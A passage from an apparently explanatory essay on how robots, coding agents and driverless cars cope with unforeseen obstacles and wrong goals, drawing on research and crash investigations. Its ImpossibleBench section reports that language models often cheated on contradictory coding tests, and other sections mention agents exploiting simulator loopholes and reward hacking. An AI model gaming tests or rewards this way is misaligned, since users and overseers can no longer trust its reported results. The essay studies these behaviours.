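After 40 million rounds, or about two weeks on one computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits. An ordinary search would have kept only the fastest gait and similar ones. The map also keeps slower gaits, such as the best one that hardly uses the middle left leg, which becomes useful if that leg breaks.

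When the robot's speed drops, it picks a gait from the map and tries it for a few seconds. It favours gaits with a high predicted speed and gaits unlike those it has already tried. It then corrects its predictions. After a single test, and ignoring errors of measurement, the correction is:

new prediction = map's prediction + similarity × (measured speed − map's prediction for the tested gait)

Similarity runs from 1 for the tested gait down to nearly 0 for very different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for gait B and 0.25 for gait C. B's similarity to A is 0.8, and C's is effectively 0. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 less than predicted. The prediction for B falls to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08, and the prediction for C stays at 0.25, so the robot skips B and tries C next. If C reaches 0.24, the robot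 stops searching, because a tested gait has exceeded 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

In separate tests, Cully and colleagues shortened one of the robot's legs, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. Each time, the speed of a standard hand-designed gait fell from 0.24 metres per second on the intact robot to between 0.03 and 0.05. With the map, the robot typically recovered to between 0.17 and 0.24 after about a minute and eight trials. The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 combinations of stuck and crooked joints. A standard search of the same kind, run directly on the 36 numbers without the map, did not find a working gait.

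The robot never identifies what is wrong with it. A system can therefore get past an obstacle it cannot represent, as long as the obstacle lowers its score and one of its existing behaviours avoids the problem. So the second of the four requirements for adjustment, representing what is wrong, is less strict than it looked.

Cully and colleagues gave the robot its simulator, the six numbers that describe a gait, and speed as the measure of success. The choice of numbers mattered little, since six picked at random from a list of 63 worked about as well. The measure of success matters more. The robot estimates its speed with a depth camera, so it could not judge its gaits if the damage broke the camera. It would also choose the fastest gait even if that gait wore out its remaining motors.

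The map must also contain a behavior that works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) discusses a related method that assumes some good gaits of the intact robot will still work after damage, and observes that this is true mainly of complex robots, such as those with many legs. A two-wheeled cart that loses a wheel has no other way to move. A map would not help the cleaning robot at the shut door either, because no combination of its four actions opens a door. Although Cully and colleagues' robot had no plan for any particular injury, its designers expected that something would break and built the recovery procedure for that reason.

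### Rules that a coding agent rewrites

If no existing behaviour gets past an obstacle, something has to write a new one. The coding agent Codex did this for the Breakout program in *Learning Beyond Gradients* when the ball was stuck in a loop at 387 points. Codex looked at a video of the game and a record of the last few dozen steps, and traced the problem to a lack of variation in the ball's path. It then wrote a rule that applies after 1,024 steps without a point and shifts the paddle's aim by 12 pixels to one side, later by 12 to the other, and then by 6 each way.

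Weng published commands that run the program with and without this rule, keeping every other setting the same. The program scores 387 without the rule and 507 with it, so the rule accounts for the gain, at least in the single game that each command plays.

The next obstacle was a fast, low ball, which the paddle tended to overshoot. Correcting for this raised the score to 839. The loop-breaking rule then became an obstacle, because near the end of the game it pulled the paddle away from where it was needed for the last few bricks. Codex made this shift fade as the ball approached and added a small correction for the paddle's delay, and the program reached the maximum score of 864.

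Weng contributed more to these results than is apparent from the scores. A plain request for a strategy that solves Breakout had produced a mediocre program. The good results came after Weng asked Codex to maintain a routine of tests, logs, videos and revisions, which let the agent see how each score came about as well as the score itself.

The same approach worked much less well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character must collect keys and avoid enemies over a long route. In an early attempt, the character got closer to a key but scored nothing. A later run reached 400 points by playing through a fixed list of 86 macro-actions, each a short sequence of moves, with essentially no reaction to what happened on the screen. The program works from one particular starting state, in a version of the game that doesn't repeat moves at random, and Weng warns readers not to take it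 for a general way to play. The adaptive process that found this route produced a program that could not adapt to new obstacles, so if an enemy turned up slightly late, the program would carry on with its list.

These are one author's reports, and Codex wrote the accounts of the individual experiments, but Weng published the code, so others can check the scores. Breakout may also be a better result than is typical. Weng had Codex work unattended on 57 Atari games, in 342 searches. On a scale where a reference human player scores 1, the median score was 0.83, even after Weng picked the better of two kinds of input for each game. Two standard reinforcement-learning programs scored 0.80 and 0.98. The comparison gives each method the same amount of play but leaves out the cost of running the coding agent.

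*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) applies the method to a different problem, controlling simulated fluids, and deliberately changes the conditions. The controllers read sensors in the fluid and adjust jets, heaters or moving walls, for instance to reduce drag. With the same amount of simulation, the rules that coding agents wrote matched or beat the best neural network in 10 of 13 tasks.

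Finished controllers then ran on harder versions of two tasks, first unchanged and then with the agent continuing to revise them. Higher scores are better.

| Change in conditions | Old rules, unchanged | After further revision |
|---|---|---|
| Flow past a cylinder, Reynolds number up from 100 to 250 (less steady flow) | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Heated fluid, Rayleigh number up from 80,000 to 400,000 (stronger convection) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

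A third test doubled the number of jets that control a falling film of liquid from five to ten. The agent kept the structure of the rules and changed only a few constants. For example, the controller now waited 8 steps instead of 11 before it responded to a wave. After about 500 practice runs, it did better than the best neural network.

Fixed rules sometimes keep working when conditions change. When Garnier and colleagues ran the original cylinder controller for 400 steps instead of 80, it stayed stable, while one of the two neural networks they compared it with did not. They also gave the agent measurements of the entire flow around the cylinder, but the best controller that used them scored worse (−0.33) than the one with ordinary sensors (−0.12). Extra features let a system represent more obstacles, but they also make the search for a good controller harder.

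OpenAI supported these experiments, and its own agent, Codex, scored highest of the four. The prompts and code are public. A more important limit for the question of adjustment is that the experiments did not let the agent change the goal. Garnier and colleagues rejected any controller that changed the reward, altered the simulator or read its hidden variables, and they warn that without such safeguards an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator. Their results are therefore good evidence that an outside agent can repair the means of reaching a goal, but they do not test whether it would notice that the reward was wrong.

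### A reward that counts as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) has the robot treat its programmed goal as possibly wrong. In the paper's example, a designer considers only environments without lava when writing a robot's reward. When the robot later encounters lava, the reward does not cover it, so a robot that simply maximises the reward drives straight in.

Their robot treats the programmed reward as a clue to the real one. It assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well, by her own standards, in the environments she considered. In symbols, let r̃ be the reward she wrote and r\* the one she really has in mind. The robot supposes that

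P(r̃ | r\*) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the real value, according to r\*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training, and β sets how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this round:

P(r\* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r\*) × P(r\*)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the robot considered each possible real reward before it saw what Alice wrote.

Suppose, with invented numbers and β = 1, that the training environment has some grass, and Alice wrote "avoid grass" when she could have written "ignore grass". If she dislikes tracks on the grass, the behaviour produced by "avoid grass" is worth 8 to her and that produced by "ignore grass" is worth 5, so she would write "avoid grass" with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or about 95%. If she doesn't care about grass, the detour is slightly wasteful, so the values are 8 for "avoid grass" and 9 for "ignore grass", and the probability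 falls to about 27%. A robot that started at 50–50 would now assign a 78% chance that she dislikes tracks on the grass.

The calculation comes out differently for lava, because there was none in training. The robot would have behaved in the same way, with the same value to Alice, whether lava is harmless or deadly. Both possibilities explain her choice of reward equally well, so the robot infers that the reward contains no information about lava, and if it started at 50–50, it stays there.

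The robot must still decide what to do when it is unsure whether lava is deadly. Suppose crossing the lava gains 4 points if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is deadly. If the two are equally likely, the average is −48, so the robot goes around. But if its prior gave deadly lava only a 1% chance, the average would be about +3 and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan cautiously, giving extra weight to the bad possibilities. They report that this can reduce both harmful side effects and reward hacking.

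The robot can be uncertain only about what its designers allow. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the method needs a prior over the possible real rewards. If that prior has no term for lava, or if the sensors cannot tell lava from red carpet, the robot will not avoid the lava. Russell's robot has the same limit. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything missing from its training will avoid harmless red carpet too.

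Inverse reward design helps with things that were absent from training, but its assumption about Alice means it can make matters worse when people overlooked a harm that was present in training. Suppose the office robot's designers forgot about plants. If the training offices had no plants, the robot treats plants like lava and leaves them alone. But if those offices were full of plants and nobody noticed the robot emptying the pots, the robot still assumes that the designers chose a reward that works well there. It therefore takes their choice as evidence that they don't mind about the soil.

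### Unfamiliar games and impossible tasks

Today's leading language models can revise their plans, write new programs and discuss what a user probably meant, so the claim that such systems cannot adjust should be tested on them too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of simple visual games with no instructions or stated objective. A player has to try actions, work out the rules from what changes, and infer what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add new objects or rules.

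The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a model gets full credit for a level if it matches their number, slightly more if it needs fewer actions, less if it needs more, and nothing if it does not finish. Later levels count for more, so if a game had three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a model that finished only the first two could score at most 50%. A low score can come from failing to solve the games or from using more actions than people do.

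People can solve all of the games. The best score by a leading model at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to an April revision of the paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The September score is evidence that one system can now largely cope with the unfamiliar, although the March scores had been strong evidence that current systems could not.

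The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The foundation treats results from this harness as the fair comparison between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. How well a system adjusts therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Codex similarly did better at Breakout once it had logs and videos.

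Developers had also known about this type of test since March, so although the individual games were new to the models in September, the general idea may not have been. The games also test only part of what adjustment requires. To do well, a model has to detect that an action failed, describe rules it wasn't given, and find another way. It also has to infer the goal, but the goal is whatever the game accepts as a win. The programmed goal and the real objective are therefore the same, so the model never has to choose between them.

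*ImpossibleBench* (2025) forces a choice between following the task description and passing the tests. It changes ordinary coding tasks so that the tests contradict the description, and a program can pass only by departing from the description. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, so the researchers don't have to argue about whether a suspicious solution was an honest mistake.

Leading models of the time often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. Doing the job properly guarantees a failing score here, unlike in *SpecBench*, so extra ability can raise the score only by helping the model get round the task. These results are a year old and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates may be different now.

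A better system finds a way through the shut door, and its score rises when it does. But the right response to the contradictory test is to leave it failing and tell the user about the contradiction. Training that rewards only passed tests would give this response no reward, and would instead reinforce any behavior that got around the test.

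## Investigations of systems in use

When a system in ordinary use causes harm, investigators have to infer the cause from sensor logs, patient records or a company's own account, whereas researchers who build a test know which fault they put into it. The people who hold the evidence often have a stake in the result. Investigators can still reconstruct what happened in great detail, but usually for only one event at a time.

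### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to decide who should get it. The software gives each patient a risk score, and the help goes to the patients with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, health systems apply this software to 70 million patients a year.

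The software was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted what their care would cost. Illness and cost usually go together because sick people need more treatment. However, Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients who are equally ill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a White patient and a Black patient each have three chronic illnesses. The White patient sees specialists regularly and will cost $9,000 next year. The Black patient has trouble getting appointments and will cost $6,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly gives the White patient the higher score. The Black patient would have to be sicker, perhaps with five chronic illnesses, to cost $9,000 and get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that among real patients with the same score, the Black patients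 were considerably sicker.

The fault was in the programmed goal. According to the slides, the software predicted costs accurately, so an engineer who checked it against that goal would have found nothing wrong, and a better predictor of cost would have had the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

Of the patients whom the software selected for extra help, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%. This estimate comes from existing records, so it measures the error in the scores but not how much healthier anyone would have become, which also depends on how well the extra help works.

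Recorded illness is also only a stand-in for actual illness, because doctors can record only what they have diagnosed, and patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If this affected the records, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one. Predicting recorded illness instead of cost would therefore be a better goal for the software, though it would still not quite match the real objective.

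The software would have met the needs of a health insurer that wanted only to forecast its spending. Whether the goal was wrong depends on what people used the system for, as with Eurisko's war fleets.

This study could measure the size of the error because the records covered all the patients, not just those who were harmed. Car crash investigators usually start from a single event.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

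A driverless car typically combines learned programs, which interpret sensor data, with rules that engineers wrote. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

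The car had time to stop. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and at 3.9 seconds the car was still about 74 metres away. By the NTSB's figures, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the software's braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It did not brake because the software never predicted that she would walk across its lane.

To predict where an object would go, the software put it in a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class usually suggested a goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with a record of where the object had been and worked out a likely path. But if the class changed, the software ignored the old record and started again. The software gave no goal to an object in the class "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was.

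| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
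| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A continuous record of her position would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road. The sensors supplied the data for such a record, but the software kept discarding it.

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, and it was not designed to account for people who cross elsewhere. Even if it had classified her correctly, it would not have assigned her a goal, such as crossing the road, though it might have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept that classification for long enough.

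Another rule took effect 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software detected that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than the car's limits allowed. In such cases, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the danger was real or the employee could take over. Uber had added the delay out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the second had passed, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It was not programmed to brake as hard as possible only to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was still travelling at about 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

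That last rule put smooth driving ahead of a softer impact, so it could be called a wrong goal, but the designers were relying on a person to brake. While the car was moving, the employee spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and its failure to supervise the people in its test cars.

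This verdict makes sense for a test car, since everyone expected the software to make mistakes and the employee was there to catch them. The NTSB's second-by-second record is more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the software failed. It indicates that the main cause was a missing provision rather than a wrong goal.

The obstacle was foreseeable, but the designers had made no provision for it. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and the NTSB described the risk from the software's limitations as "anticipated". Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times without exposing the gap.

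Uber later changed the software to keep an object's record when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a crash. Testing whether a different design would have saved the woman requires rerunning the event with that design, which is possible only in a simulation.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. It had come with the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies.

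This is a good reason to think that the simpler system would have helped, but Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulation also covered only situations in which braking was right, so it could not measure how often the system would have braked unnecessarily. Uber had introduced its one-second delay because of such false alarms.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

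On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which braked hard but ran over her. The taxi stopped with the woman underneath, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her.

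Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of its robotaxi crash, and published Exponent's analysis with the report by Cruise's lawyers (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents to show how the events were related.

The taxi moved because of a rule that was meant to reduce danger. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), in many cases the car would pull over out of traffic after a collision, and in others it would stay where it was. The software's choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane obstructs traffic. Koopman suggests that the designers may also have been reacting to public criticism of earlier incidents in which driverless taxis had blocked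 streets.

Several things then went wrong in sequence:

1. The software had lost track of exactly where the woman was and took the impact for a collision on the side of the car. It therefore chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
2. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have been good enough. But the software's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and set off to find another.
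3. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.
4. Her body held back one of the rear wheels. The software registered the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The taxi began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it first stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision the car should wait briefly for these staff, even if waiting holds up traffic.

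The rule worked as written, but it was applied to a false description of the situation. The software's description of a collision had no entry for a person under the car, so the software could not choose a response suited to that situation. The rule was probably reasonable for most collisions, and the case is more like the shut door than the hospital scores.

Cruise had already guarded against part of what went wrong in Tempe. Its software also repeatedly reclassified the woman, but after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the changing classifications therefore did not affect the decision to pull over. This safeguard did not protect against the error about her position.

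Exponent and Koopman accept the same measurements of the first impact but disagree about what people should expect of the taxi. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman objects that a human driver is too low a standard, because companies promote driverless cars as having faster reactions than people. He also points out that, 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision. The software did not act on this because it checked for conflicts with the taxi's own path but not for collisions between other road users.

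Cruise paid for both reports. Smith (2024), commenting for Stanford University on the law firm's report, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The findings that embarrass the company are therefore the easiest to believe, such as Exponent's remark that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

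After studying its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that its software would cause another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The accident itself does little to narrow this range. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, and the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% if the average is one in 10 million miles and about 5% if it is one in 100 million.

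Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the October accident. But the engineers knew about that accident when they wrote the update, so this result is weak evidence of how the car would handle the next unusual collision.

### Waymo cars in a power failure

Two years after the Cruise taxi moved when it should have stayed still, a number of Waymo's driverless taxis in the same city stopped when they should have kept going. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

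Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company designed its cars to treat an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Occasionally a car also requests confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections one Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that they created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

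An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes half a minute, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, the cars send two requests a minute and get an answer almost at once. During a power failure they send 30 a minute, and the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a car that joins the queue will wait half an hour, although neither the cars nor the staff have done anything differently.

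Asking for help is a good way for a single car to handle an unfamiliar situation. Waymo had a rule for one dark traffic light, but it had not prepared well enough for thousands of them on the same day.

Investigators who look for one faulty part can easily miss a failure of this kind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recommends studying the properties of the whole system. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with complex interactions and tightly connected parts. Waymo's cars drove separately but shared the same streets and depended on the same people for help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software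 and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

As the power failure went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported in January 2026 that the company was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power failures. This adds to what the cars can represent, so they could distinguish a regional failure from a single broken light and follow a different rule for each.

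The evidence for this case is weaker than for the two crashes because the explanation comes from Waymo, not from an investigation. A failure rate also can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings without knowing how many times a car got stuck. A backlog may not be the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach the staff. More staff would shorten a queue but would not help those cars. Axios also raised the possibility of an earthquake, flood or fire, in which hundreds of stationary cars could do much more harm. It is unclear whether an update about power failures would help in those emergencies.

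### Systems that adjust while in use

Engineers changed the software after all three driving incidents. None of the cars got past its obstacle by learning during the incident. A car that adapted while driving might have done better, but such adaptation can cause failures of its own.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe a failure in the adaptive controllers that engineers began to use for industrial equipment in the 1970s and 1980s. Such a controller keeps estimating how the equipment responds and adjusts its own behaviour to match. Some of these controllers worked well for a long time, suddenly made the equipment swing back and forth, and then settled down again. Engineers called this "bursting". While the equipment ran steadily, the controller received too little information to keep its estimates accurate, so they drifted. The swings then provided enough information for the controller to correct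 itself.

In a made-up example, a heating controller has learned that each minute of heating warms a room by half a degree. During a mild month it hardly uses the heater, and small measurement errors lower its estimate to a tenth of a degree. On the next cold evening, the room needs to be two degrees warmer. The controller should heat for four minutes but heats for 20, and the room ends up eight degrees too hot. The controller's goal was correct, but it failed because it kept updating its estimate when it had almost no useful data.
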